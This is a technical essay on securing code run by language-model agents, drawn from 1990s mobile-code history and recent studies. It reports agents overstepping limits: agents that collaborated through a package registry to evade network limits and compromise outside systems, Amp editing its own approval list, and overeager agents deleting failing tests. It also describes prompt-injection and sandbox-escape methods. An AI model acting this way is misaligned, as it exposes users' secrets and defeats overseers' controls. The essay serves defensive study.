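# What mobile-code security teaches about running code for AI agents

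## What was mobile code, and what do AI agents run now?

Mobile code is code made in one place and sent to another to run, often without anyone deliberately installing it. In *Mobile Code and Security*, McGraw and Felten (1998) defined it as code that crosses a network during its lifetime and executes at the destination. Their examples included Java, JavaScript, PostScript files and Word macros. The machine, account or service that runs such code is the host. Mobile-code security developed in the 1990s to address how a host could run a stranger's program without being harmed.

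The question has returned with language-model agents. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. In a language-model agent, the model also chooses actions, such as commands and tool calls, and receives their results. Many agents write short programs as they work and run them immediately, often before anyone has read them.

### The host's problem

Running other people's software was risky before the web existed. Users searched an index called Archie for free programs, fetched them from public file servers and ran them, and some caught a virus or a Trojan horse (a useful program that also serves someone else's purposes). By the late 1980s, as McGraw and Felten recount, some programs came with a checksum, a short digest computed from the file, that let users confirm the file had arrived intact. A checksum did not protect users from a Trojan horse that the program's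 own author had put there.

Those users at least knew that they were installing something. With Java and JavaScript, clicking a link could download and start a program without the reader noticing. Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues observed that people had been distributing software over the internet for years, but that applets and plug-ins greatly increased the risk because they were everywhere and blended into the page.

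*The Safe-Tcl Security Model* (Levy, Demailly and colleagues, 1998) pointed out that a program ordinarily has all the privileges of the person who started it. It can therefore change that person's files, send mail in their name, open network connections and start other programs. In this field, authority means everything a piece of code can cause to happen, directly or through others. Ambient authority is authority that code has because of the account it runs under, without anyone having explicitly granted it.

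Levy and colleagues sorted possible attacks into four groups. Integrity attacks alter or delete information, privacy attacks leak it, impersonation attacks act in the user's name, and denial-of-service attacks disrupt the machine's normal operation, for instance by filling the disk. They doubted that any policy could remove all these risks, since one that strict would make applets useless. They aimed instead for a level of risk at which applets were still worth using.

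### Four systems of the 1990s

Safe-Tcl was designed for email. *Mail-Enabled Applications* (Borenstein and Rose, 1993) specified it as a language for messages that contain a program, which runs when the recipient reads the message. *EMail With A Mind of Its Own*, a conference paper Borenstein wrote in June 1994, said that such a language must let people read a message from their "mortal enemy" without coming to harm. To protect recipients, the designers took a small scripting language, Tcl, removed every command that touched files or ran system commands, and added narrower replacements.

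Sun Microsystems released Java in mid-1995 as part of its HotJava browser, and Netscape soon licensed it for Navigator, the leading browser of the time. A Java applet arrives as bytecode, instructions for an abstract machine that the browser's runtime system carries out. Java's protection was type safety, which prevents an applet from forging a pointer into memory or calling a private function. The applet therefore has to go through library routines, where a component named the SecurityManager grants or refuses sensitive requests. Within a year of the release, *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) described this design and reported a significant number of flaws in it and in the browsers that used it.

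Telescript, from the company General Magic, let a running program move to another computer with its instructions and current state, then continue running there. Such programs were called mobile agents in the 1990s, and they had nothing to do with language models. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes how an agent could buy theatre seats on a ticket seller's server, then move to a florist's server and order a dozen roses for the same evening. For protection, General Magic relied on permits, which listed what an agent could do and how much it could use, and on a rule that no agent could conceal whom it represented.

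Microsoft released ActiveX in 1996. ActiveX controls were commonly native machine code. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, the browser downloaded a control, optionally checked a digital signature, loaded the control into its own address space and executed it. The CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000) reports that a control could then do anything the user could. Users therefore had to rely on knowing who had signed a control for protection.

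### Six families of protection

In *Mobile code security*, Rubin and Geer (1998) compared sandboxes, code signing, firewalls and proof-carrying code, and concluded that a combination was probably best. If we add permits and user dialogs, the decade's designs fall roughly into six groups: confine the code, limit and delegate its authority, meter its resources, check it before it runs, ask the user, and trust its signer.

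To confine code is to run it inside a sandbox, an enforced boundary on what the code can reach. Safe-Tcl has an in-language sandbox, meaning the interpreter that runs the untrusted script also enforces the boundary. The version that Levy and colleagues describe uses two interpreters. The untrusted script, or applet, runs in a "safe" interpreter, where it cannot use the ordinary command for opening a network connection. An alias with the same name passes the request to a trusted "master" interpreter. A few lines of script there check the address and port against a list and open the connection only if they match.

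The boundaries on offer to people who run agents mostly sit lower down:

- A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system that still shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system.
- A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, started quickly for one workload.
- WebAssembly (Wasm) is a portable instruction format whose modules can touch only their own memory and the functions that the host gives them. WASI is the set of standard interfaces through which a module gets files, network access and other resources.

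Egress control can go with any of these. It limits the outside destinations and services that sandboxed code can contact.

Once code is inside a boundary, someone still has to decide what authority to give it. Under the rule of least authority, code gets only the authority its task needs. One way to follow the rule is to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and permit its use. A program that holds a capability for one file can use that file but cannot even request another. Attenuated delegation means passing on a weaker version of the authority one holds.

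Telescript had a version of this, although White uses "capability" more loosely, for a right written into a permit. Three parties could each issue an agent a permit: the person or firm it represented, the place it was visiting, and the operator of the wider region of the network. The agent could do only what all three permits allowed, so its rights could change as it travelled. When an agent created another, it could pass on only rights it had itself.

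Permits also set limits for resource metering, which means counting and capping the processor time, memory, money or calls that code uses. An agent might have a maximum lifetime in seconds, a maximum size in bytes and an allowance of computation, and the system destroyed it if it exceeded them. It also had to share its allowance with any agents it created, so it couldn't get more resources by creating more agents. White's sample shopping agent uses at most 90% of its time and computation while it is away and keeps the rest for the return trip.

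Java's bytecode verifier checks code before it runs, looking for violations of the type rules when a program loads. Some checks on storing values in arrays have to wait until the program is running. Proof-carrying code takes this advance checking further. The producer sends a formal proof that the program obeys the host's safety rules, and the host only has to check the proof, which is far easier than constructing one.

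The remaining designs rely on someone's judgement. A permission prompt asks the user to approve an action before it happens. HotJava showed one most times an applet tried to read or write local files, and Safe-Tcl let an untrusted program send mail or print only after the user had seen the data and agreed. Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a piece of code, which shows which key signed it and that the code has not changed since. Microsoft's scheme was Authenticode, and users could set Internet Explorer to run only controls from particular publishers. The CERT Coordination Center warned that a signature shows where a control came from but does not guarantee that its author is well-meaning or competent.

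### One turn of a language-model agent

Suppose that a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The model cannot open a file or run a test. It typically sits on a provider's servers, and all it puts out is text. The rest is the work of the harness, the ordinary software around the model that carries out its actions and returns the results. One turn goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model its input: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's request, and a record of the work so far.
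2. The model emits either an answer in prose or a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here the tool is a command shell and the argument is the command that runs the test. It could as well be twenty lines of Python that the model has just composed.
3. The harness reads the call and applies its rules. It may run the call at once, refuse it, or put a permission prompt in front of the developer.
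4. The executor, the part of the harness that runs code the model has produced, starts a process (inside a sandbox, if there is one) and collects whatever the process prints, error messages included.
5. The harness adds that output to the model's input and calls the model again.

The loop runs until the model returns an answer instead of a tool call, or until the harness reaches a limit on turns or cost. When the model runs remotely, the code in step 2 is mobile code by McGraw and Felten's definition, because it travels as text from the provider's servers across the network and executes on the host. If the model runs on the host itself, the code doesn't cross a network, but the host is hardly safer, because it still runs a program that its owner did not choose line by line.

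White's argument for mobile agents also applies to letting a model write programs instead of giving it a fixed menu of operations. To delete every file over two months old from a distant server, a conventional client requests the list of files and then sends a separate request for each deletion. Counting replies, that takes 2(n+1) messages to delete n files. A mobile agent travels to the server once and deletes the files there. Similarly, a model whose only tool deletes one file at a time has to make a call for every file, and each call and result lengthens its input. If it can write a script, it can do the whole job in one call, but the harness then has to judge a program instead of one named operation on one named file.

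The damage a bad command can do depends on which of the host's files, credentials and network connections the executor can reach. In the simplest arrangement, the whole harness runs on the developer's laptop, and the executor starts ordinary processes under the developer's account. These processes can access the project and the rest of the home directory, which may hold keys for logging in to servers. By default, they also inherit environment variables, which often contain access tokens, and have unrestricted network access. This is the ambient authority that Levy and colleagues described in 1998, and it is the same whichever model the harness uses.

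An operator who uses a container can give the agent the project folder and keep the keys outside. But the agent may need a credential for the task, say to submit its fix to the company's code repository. Somebody then has to either put a token in the container or set up a proxy outside it that holds the token and makes the request for the agent. If the agent runs in a sandbox rented from a cloud provider, it can't reach the laptop's files at all. It can still put at risk the rented machine and every account whose credentials are on it, and those accounts may be worth more than the laptop.

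### Tools, skills and injected text

A tool is any operation that the harness offers to the model by name, such as reading a file or searching the web. Some tools come with the harness, but tools can also come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting tools that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Some servers are remote services, and others are programs that the user downloads and runs locally. A local server has the user's ambient authority unless someone confines it, which a sandbox around the executor does not necessarily do.

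A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task, such as filling in forms. The instructions go into the model's input and the scripts go to the executor. Safe-Tcl had a loosely similar feature, which let a program use a library of extensions held locally or in a repository elsewhere on the network. Borenstein said such libraries should refer only to sources the user trusts.

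Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the developer's request, the output of commands and the contents of web pages all reach the model as text in one sequence. Harnesses label the parts, but the labels do not reliably stop a model from treating a sentence in a document as an order. In the example of the failing test, an attacker could have left a comment in the test file telling coding agents to send a configuration file to an outside address. If the model follows the comment, its next tool call is a command that sends the file, and the executor runs it like any other, even though the attacker wrote no code. In 1998 Levy and colleagues were already worried that the line between programs and data was blurring, because viewing a document could start a program that came with it. With an agent, the document's text can be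 enough to cause code to run, even if no program comes with it.

Anyone who runs such an agent therefore needs to know which of the 1990s designs protect a host when the code comes from a language model, and which of the failures that followed Java and ActiveX are now being repeated by agent builders.

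## Does the old threat model fit code written by a language model?

A threat model describes who might attack a system and how. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999) was published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-19. Its model has two parts, a mobile agent and the host platform that runs it, and it sorts threats into four categories by who attacks whom. NIST withdrew the document in 2018, noting that technology had become significantly more complex. The categories are still useful for finding out what has changed, because each pairs an attacker with a victim.

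| Who attacks whom | Threats listed in 1999 | Counterpart with language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent against platform | Masquerading, denial of service, unauthorised access | Code that the model wrote or fetched reads the host's keys, exhausts its resources or takes over the machine |
| Agent against agent | Masquerading, denial of service, unauthorised access, repudiation (denying a past transaction) | One agent passes injected text to another, or reads files left over from another agent's session |
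| Platform against agent | Masquerading, denial of service, eavesdropping, alteration | A tool returns false results, or someone poisons the agent's memory or its model |
| Outsiders against platform | Masquerading, denial of service, unauthorised access, copying and replaying messages | An outsider attacks the harness over the network, or plants text where the agent will read it |

The threat that an agent poses to its platform changes little when a language model writes the code. Jansen and Karygiannis pointed out that a platform has to run code from outside its organisation that has had no "a priori review", and that such code can do harm through a programming error as well as by design. Both points apply to a script that a model has just written.

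Attacks between agents also carry over, and agents can work together against the host. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared package registry, a service from which programs download libraries. They also used the registry to get around limits on their network access, and then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the model's safeguards were switched off, but no outside attacker directed the agents.

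Hostile platforms were an especially hard problem for mobile agents, since a host can read and alter any program it runs. They matter less for language-model agents, because such an agent usually works for whoever runs its harness. The remaining risk is that something misleads or corrupts the agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts poisoning of the model or the memory among the most severe threats but also among the less practical, since in its scheme the attacker needs access to the agent's internals.

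The category for outsiders fits worst. In 1999 an outsider sent requests to the platform, or intercepted an agent on its way there. With prompt injection, the outsider only has to put text on a web page, and an agent that the host itself started carries out the attack from inside the platform. In NIST's terms, the attack begins as outsider against platform and ends as agent against platform. Jansen and Karygiannis wanted platforms to authenticate each agent before running it, but that check would not help here, because the agent's identity is genuine.

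### Four routes by which code arrives

An applet's author decided what it would do and finished the code before it reached the host, though the host might know nothing about the author. Code now reaches a host in four ways, which differ in who the adversary is and how much the host can find out beforehand.

The model writes the code, so there may be no adversary, or the adversary may be someone whose text the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted, without assuming either that it is sound or that it has hidden faults. The host has the user's request and the list of available tools, but the program does not exist until just before it runs. The harness can inspect the program then, but it cannot look up a publisher or check how an earlier version behaved on other machines, because neither exists.

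The model's program may also download packages, which are libraries that other people have published. The adversary is then a package's author, or someone who has taken over the author's account. Kim and colleagues class malicious packages as injected data, because the attacker doesn't have to give the model any instructions. A host can check a package's name, version and publisher before the download, but it can't predict which package the model will pick unless it restricts the choice to an approved list.

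Tools and skills that a person has installed are closest to the 1990s case. The adversary is the publisher, and the person had a chance to review the tool or skill before installing it. But a tool's description goes into the model's input, so a publisher can attack through the description alone and ship harmless code. This is known as tool poisoning. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5% and conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2%. It also cites an analysis of skills that found that a single approval stays in force indefinitely.

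Finally, an adversary can use text to steer what the model writes. The adversary is anyone who can put words where the agent will read them, such as in a bug report or an email. The host can find out very little beforehand, because no foreign code arrives for it to check. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares this to dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches more code. Browsers do this constantly and have ways to control it. A website's owner decides which scripts the page may load, each script comes from a known address, and a sandbox limits what the script can reach. An agent's harness has no equivalent of the website's owner, and an instruction's origin is hard to establish once it is in the model's input. The agent also can't ignore all outside instructions, because a tool's documentation consists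 of them.

### How a benign model comes to write hostile code

A model with no hidden aims and an honest provider can still write a program that harms the host. In the simplest case, it follows a planted instruction, like the comment in the failing test file.

Teaching models to ignore planted instructions would not remove the problem. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a tool whose documentation includes sample calls. A model may ignore every command in that documentation and still copy a poisoned sample into its own code, because it needs the documentation to use the tool. They argue from first principles that if a model acts on some data, its output has to reflect that data. Even without an attacker, a model can misread the request or make a mistake in the code.

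Judging code by where it came from, a habit of the 1990s, works less well when a language model writes the code. ActiveX users relied on knowing who had signed a control. A model's provider may deserve the same confidence, but its reputation is poor evidence about any one script, because the same model may write a harmless script and later write a harmful one after reading a different web page.

### Least privilege when "there is no program"

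If the host can't judge the code, it can still limit what the code can do. The rule of least authority, which most of this literature calls least privilege, dates to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder stated it as a rule about programs.

Language models pose a problem because, as Christodorescu and colleagues put it, "there is no program". The model can perform so many different tasks that it amounts to all possible programs. An Android app, by contrast, does a fixed set of things. Its developer selects permissions for those things, the user sees the list, and an analyst can study the app's code to work out why it needs each one. An agent has no such developer, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security.

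Their example is a browser agent asked to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code, saying that the work is done. A least-privilege policy would let the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and deny it everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. Suppose the user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The harness could wipe the agent's context and work out a new policy from scratch, which is safe but throws away useful information. It could instead adjust the policy while the model's input still contains text from the issue, which an attacker may have written.

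The permissions a tool should have depend on what the user asked for, even if someone has carefully reviewed the tool. *SkillScope* (2026) describes a skill that collects information about the machine and sends a report to a configured address. Doing so is appropriate if the user asked for a repository analysis with that information and a synchronised report, but under another request it exceeds what the user authorised.

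*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels at which an agent's authority has to be limited: which tools the model sees, which of them the current step may use, what arguments it may pass, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Models don't do this well by themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which 6 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a weaker one would have sufficed.

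*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute a fresh set of permissions each time. The agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable the model is.

That last point seems right, and it is an advantage over the human case, but it depends on software translating the request correctly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that requests are often ambiguous and that a manipulated request may include more than the user intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that existing systems usually have another language model do the translation and don't check the result. Such a system may strictly enforce the wrong policy.

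### Two penetration tests of commercial-grade agents

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agent products. They wanted to know whether stricter coding standards and formal reviews had made such products safer than open-source agents.

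The first product was an assistant for GitHub, a site where developers store code and report bugs in threads called issues. A developer started it by adding a special tag to an issue. The assistant passed the issue's text, all its comments and a copy of the repository to one or more agents, which looked for the bug and proposed a fix. A judging step then chose among their answers. Another tag started a second stage, which wrote the code change and returned it for a developer to approve.

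The testers considered two kinds of attacker. A contributor can read the code and open issues but can't change anything, and has to wait for an owner to apply the tag. An owner can also alter the repository's files. The testers had the product's source code and a separate copy of the system to attack, which made the work faster, but they thought a determined outsider could have learned much the same by experimenting.

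The assistant's developers told the testers that a user who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub's formatting allows text that is hidden when the site displays the page. The owner saw an ordinary bug report and tagged it without seeing the attacker's instructions, which the assistant read in the raw text.

Visible text could mislead the assistant as well. When an issue described an error that didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct, so a contributor could invent a fault and influence the "fix". The assistant also posted detailed feedback on failed attempts, which an attacker could use to practise on their own repository.

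A list of approved commands was supposed to prevent anything worse. The developers had started with the commands that agents commonly used in benchmark tests, removed those they considered dangerous, and banned certain options of the rest. But several approved commands had little-known features that start other programs. The software also skipped the list of banned commands whenever a command matched the approved list, so the testers could run whatever they liked. Going by the figures Rashidi collected, most real lists of banned commands share this weakness.

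The container was the last barrier, but from inside it the testers connected to their own server and took interactive control. The container still had access to internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of other repositories that used the assistant, so a bug report in one repository had become a way into others. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the commands came from a trusted internal service, not an unfamiliar address.

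The second product let customers build and publish their own chatbots, which they could give a Python interpreter or new tools they had written. The testers assumed the attacker was an ordinary customer and looked for ways to get from a chatbot into the underlying platform. They did not consider customers who publish a malicious chatbot.

When prompted for code that would open a connection to an outside server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. Running code through the tool builder was even easier, because its debugging function ran a customer's code without involving the model. In both cases, the code ran in a container with no limits on outgoing connections and very little filtering of system calls (requests to the kernel). The container also held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files from one session were still there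 in later containers, so one customer might find another's data.

The old threat model fits the second test better than the first. In the second test, the attacker was a stranger who submitted code, a threat hosts already faced in the 1990s, and the break-in did not depend on the language model. Jansen and Karygiannis had warned in 1999 about residual data in caches and temporary storage. In the first test, a contributor only had to submit a bug report, so screening incoming code for malice would not have helped.

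Formal review did not prevent these failures in the two products, though two products from one team's files can't show how common such failures are. To see whether security had improved, Eykholt and colleagues examined the February 2026 version of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. It had many more defences, including containers for running tools, but its main session ran outside any sandbox by default, usually with the user's full privileges. An injected instruction could in theory make the agent edit its own configuration and switch off its defences.

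### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines which classical security principles were violated in a broader sample of eleven attacks on well-known agents. Christodorescu and colleagues had published the same eleven cases a year earlier, and the two groups of authors largely overlap, so the two publications count as one analysis.

The trusted computing base is the set of components that security depends on, such as the operating system and the sandbox. Tamper resistance means that an attacker can't alter those components. Complete mediation means that the system checks every request. Secure information flow means that sensitive data doesn't end up where it shouldn't, even when the program had good reason to read it. The fifth principle is that designs should account for human error.

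| Principle | Attacks that violated it, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 |

In one case, a hidden instruction in a source file caused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys and send them out through the address lookup of a network diagnostic command. The harness required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for this one. In another case, an injected instruction led the coding agent Amp to edit its own settings file and add commands to the list of those it could run without approval. This is a failure of tamper resistance, because the agent could write to the file that restricted it.

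The counts deserve some caution. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote the 2025 report. Many of them demonstrate how to steal data, which helps explain why information flow has a perfect score. The case descriptions also don't quite match the totals. For example, the description of an attack that planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory lists a breach of least privilege that the paper's table omits.

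A more serious difficulty is that knowing which principle an attack violated doesn't tell builders how to prevent it. Classical systems enforce information flow by attaching labels to data and tracking them as a program runs. A language model mixes all its inputs, so the only safe assumption is that its output carries every input's labels. Before long every piece of data has every label, and the labels are useless. So agent builders can't yet precisely apply the principle that covers all eleven attacks. Least privilege and tamper resistance cover fewer cases, but builders can apply parts of them now. For example, Amp's settings file could have been read-only.

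### The case for defending the model as well

A host that applied all five principles could still permit the wrong action. An agent that has to repair tests needs permission to change the test files, which also lets it delete the failing test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) lists deleting a failing test among the destructive shortcuts it looks for. Such actions don't require an attacker. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code exceeded its instructions in 17.1% of harmless tasks when the prompt did not state what it was authorised to do.

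Rashidi describes the gap as the difference between whether a type of action is allowed and whether a particular action should happen now. None of the access-control papers in his review addresses it. The same gap appears in security testing, where an agent may have permission to attack a simulated target but not a real one. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) notes that an agent that can reach a service over the network isn't necessarily authorised to attack it. Telling authorised targets from merely reachable ones requires an understanding of the task, and the model is the component best placed to have one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes part of this, saying that words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context in a way that formal policy languages can't express.

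So there is a good case for training models to resist injection and stay within their instructions, but a much weaker one for relying on that training alone. The chatbot platform's model recognised dangerous code and ran it anyway. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) judges defences by three old criteria for a security check: nothing can bypass it, nothing can tamper with it, and someone can verify that it works. Rules written into the model's input fail all three, since the model may not follow them, injected text can override them, and nobody can inspect the network closely enough to predict their effect. Checks outside the model can meet the first two criteria, although deployed ones still fell short in the paper's experiments.

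Sceptics reply that a sufficiently capable model will break out of whatever contains it, and can cite the Hugging Face incident. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the containment there was incomplete because the package registry could send requests to the internet on the agents' behalf, bypassing the limits on direct connections. This diagnosis is fair, but someone could offer it after almost any escape. To benefit from it, a host's operator has to find every such indirect path before the agents do, which the paper acknowledges is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

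Some designs already divide the work between a model and fixed controls. In CaMeL, a model writes a plan as code, and a separate interpreter runs the plan and enforces a policy. Claude Code combines a model's assessment of each action with fixed permission rules and an optional sandbox. For the agent with the failing test, a sandbox can keep the developer's login keys out of reach whatever code the model writes. Whether the agent repairs the test or deletes it still depends on the model, or on someone who reads the change before accepting it.

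## Can a language interpreter confine untrusted code from the inside?

Suppose the operator of the agent with the failing test wants to let the model write Python but keep the developer's login keys away from it. The interpreter already carries out every operation in a script, so it could refuse the dangerous ones. The operator would then not need a container or a virtual machine, and the script could call the harness's own functions directly. Designers have been building such in-language sandboxes since the early 1990s. Tcl still has one, but Python's developers abandoned theirs.

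### Safe-Tcl's two interpreters

Safe-Tcl borrowed its design from operating systems. An ordinary program can't write to the disk directly. It makes a system call, and the kernel checks the request before writing. Ousterhout, who created Tcl, proposed the same arrangement for the language in *Evaluating Untrusted Scripts*. A trusted interpreter had every Tcl command and ran the user's own scripts. Incoming scripts ran in an untrusted interpreter that lacked the dangerous commands, so they had to request those operations from the trusted interpreter.

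The version that Levy and colleagues describe hides dangerous commands from the applet instead of deleting them. When the applet requests a network connection through an alias and the master approves it, the master runs the original, hidden `socket` command inside the safe interpreter. The command has to run there because a connection belongs to the interpreter that opened it, so the applet couldn't use one opened in the master's interpreter. The applet can't call the hidden command itself or create aliases.

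Tcl suited this design unusually well. A script can do only what the commands in its interpreter allow, and one process can hold several interpreters that share no commands or variables. Arguments and results can pass between them as plain text. An alias can also permit only part of a command. In an example on the Tcl developers' site, the replacement for the `file` command allows a few harmless path-name operations, such as extracting a file's extension, and refuses everything else.

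Levy and colleagues concluded from the work that "safe features do not compose", a lesson that applies to every later design. An applet that can contact machines outside the company's firewall but none inside is safe, and so is one that can read local files but has no other way to communicate. An applet with both abilities can send the files out. Safe-Tcl therefore gave each applet a single policy for its whole lifetime, and its designers preferred many small policies to a large one because people can analyse a small one.

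The protection added little overhead. On a 233 MHz Pentium, calling a trivial command through an alias took about 10 microseconds, compared with 5 for a direct call. But the 1998 version had no limit on processor time, and the whole scheme relied on the Tcl interpreter having no exploitable bugs. Safe Tcl is still in the language, and the documentation for version 9.0, Tcl's *safe*, describes a refinement that gives the script only tokens in place of real directory names. Its long survival is encouraging, though attackers have probably had far less reason to study Tcl applets than Java ones.

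### Python's padded cell

Python's designers had the same aim as Safe-Tcl's and also described it as a "padded cell". Python's *Restricted Execution* describes two modules, rexec and Bastion. Trusted code, called the supervisor, sets up a restricted environment and replaces sensitive functions with its own versions under the same names. For instance, it might redefine `open` so that a script can read files in one directory but gets an error if it tries to write. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used the modules to run applets.

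Unlike Safe-Tcl, Python kept trusted and untrusted code in one interpreter, where both handled the same kinds of objects. The interpreter treated code as restricted if its table of built-in functions was not the standard one. Restricted code could not access certain attributes, including the one that exposes a function's global variables.

Python 2.2 then introduced "new-style" classes, which made a built-in type such as the file type behave like any other class. Martin v. Löwis, a Python developer, explained in a newsgroup discussion (v. Loewis (2004), in *Creating a capabilities-based restricted execution system*) that a script could therefore get any object's class and call it to make new objects of the same kind. In principle, a script that held one open file could open a different one without passing any of the supervisor's checks. Python had an extra guard for files, but the problem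 wasn't limited to them.

Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, disabled the rexec and Bastion modules in January 2003. He wrote in his note on the change, *python/dist/src/Lib Bastion.py,1.6,1.7* (2003), that rexec was "not safe since the new-style classes". Nobody had ever exhaustively audited rexec, according to a notice that Germano passed on to developers of the graphics program Blender in *Security and the rexec module* (2003).

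### Why the filter has to win every time

In the discussion of whether to repair rexec, a contributor suggested separating the few dangerous forms of introspection from the many harmless ones. (Introspection, or reflection, is a program's ability to examine its own parts while it runs.) Van Rossum doubted that anyone could, because "harmful access may be granted via innocent-looking access". For example, a script that can read a function's global variables can get the unrestricted version of `open`.

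His point generalises. In Python an object leads to its class, the class leads to its parent classes, and those lead to every other class derived from them. Functions lead to the variables of the module that defined them. The objects in a running Python process therefore form a graph, with an arrow from each object to every other object that a program can obtain from it. The sandbox gives the script a few objects to start from, and it confines the script only if no chain of permitted arrows leads from them to something dangerous, such as a function that opens files or starts programs. A filter has to cut every such chain, because an attacker needs only one. Each new version of the language can also add arrows, as happened with rexec.

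The argument applies to shared objects, not to interpreters in general. In Safe-Tcl, the applet's interpreter and the master share no objects and are connected only by aliases. A reviewer can check the boundary by reading the aliases one by one, whereas Python had no comparable list.

### Three years of pysandbox

Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, tested the argument by building a sandbox. A programmer known as Tav had published a small Python sandbox in 2010 and challenged the core developers to break it, which they quickly did. Stinner thought the idea was worth saving and added more protections. As he explained in *Python jails* (2011), his pysandbox used an allowed list for built-in functions and a blocked list for the attributes of objects.

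In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) describes how visitors to a French chat channel could send code to a bot that ran it in the sandbox, and many came to look for holes. Three months after the first release, someone found that a script could alter the table of built-in functions and so tamper with the sandbox's checks. Stinner blocked several ordinary dictionary operations, but someone then found another method that could alter the table. He later removed the time limit because it did not stop long computations inside functions written in C.

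In 2013, participants in a security contest found two more escapes in less than a day. One used the function that compiles source code. When given a file that is not valid Python, the function shows the offending line in its syntax error, so a script could read any file on the disk a line at a time. The other used a context manager, the mechanism behind Python's `with` statement, to get an error report and follow it back to the trusted code's variables.

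The compiler escape convinced Stinner that the design was wrong. He had blocked the functions for opening files, but an unrelated function had read a file anyway. To be sure of the sandbox, someone would have had to audit the core of Python, more than 126,000 lines of C. His protections also made the language almost unusable. A script could not delete an entry from a dictionary, and the host could not pass it arbitrary objects. He wrote that pysandbox could not be used in practice for anything more complex than evaluating "1+(2*3)".

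Stinner now advised people to put the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. The pysandbox project page gives the same advice: "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!" Google seems to have known this already. In 2010 Stinner found seven vulnerabilities in an hour in what he took to be the Python sandbox of App Engine, Google's service for hosting web applications. He reported in *Challenge* (2010) that Google replied that the Python layer was only a developer tool that imitated the real sandbox in the operating system.

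Some participants in the 2013 discussion wondered whether the fault lay in this one implementation of Python, in which case a restricted subset of the language might still work. Nick Coghlan, another core developer, replied to *The pysandbox project is broken* that the only sandboxes he even remotely trusted were at the operating-system level (Coghlan, 2013). He thought that even Lua, a much smaller language than Python, was hard to secure inside a host's process.

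### The end of Java's Security Manager

Java's maintainers now give similar advice. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley (2024) tell developers to sandbox Java from outside, with containers, hypervisors or operating system features. The SecurityManager, which had restricted applets' access to the user's files since Java's first release, relied on library code to call it before every sensitive operation. That was feasible when Java had eight core packages, but *JEP 486* counts over 1,000 methods that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to elevate their own. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), which deprecated the SecurityManager, describes a permission scheme so laborious that developers often granted every permission, and so slow that Java left it off by default for programs started from the command line. Java 24 permanently disabled the SecurityManager, mainly because it took so much work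 to maintain and was little used once browsers stopped running applets. The case is therefore weaker evidence than pysandbox that a sandbox inside the language runtime can't hold.

That advice was harder to follow in the 1990s. Levy and colleagues wrote in 1998 that there was "no practical mechanism for restricting what machine code can do", and that interpreted languages were attractive partly for that reason. Agent builders now have outer boundaries readily available, so an in-language sandbox has to provide something those boundaries don't.

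### How smolagents runs a model's code

People are still drawn to confining code inside the interpreter because it is convenient. Smolagents is an open-source library from Hugging Face for building agents that act by writing snippets of Python. Its LocalPythonExecutor runs those snippets on the user's machine. According to *Secure code execution*, an early Hugging Face guide, the developers rebuilt a more secure interpreter "from the ground up" instead of using the standard Python one.

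Taken together, the guides, the reference pages and the published reports of flaws show how it works:

1. A parser turns the model's code into a syntax tree, in which each node is one operation. For `x = 1 + 3`, the tree has an assignment at the top, an addition below it and two numbers below that.
2. The executor walks through the tree and passes each node to a handler for that kind of operation, such as a function call or a `with` statement. It refuses any operation for which the developers wrote no handler.
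3. When the code imports a module, the executor compares the name with a list of allowed imports, which the user can extend.
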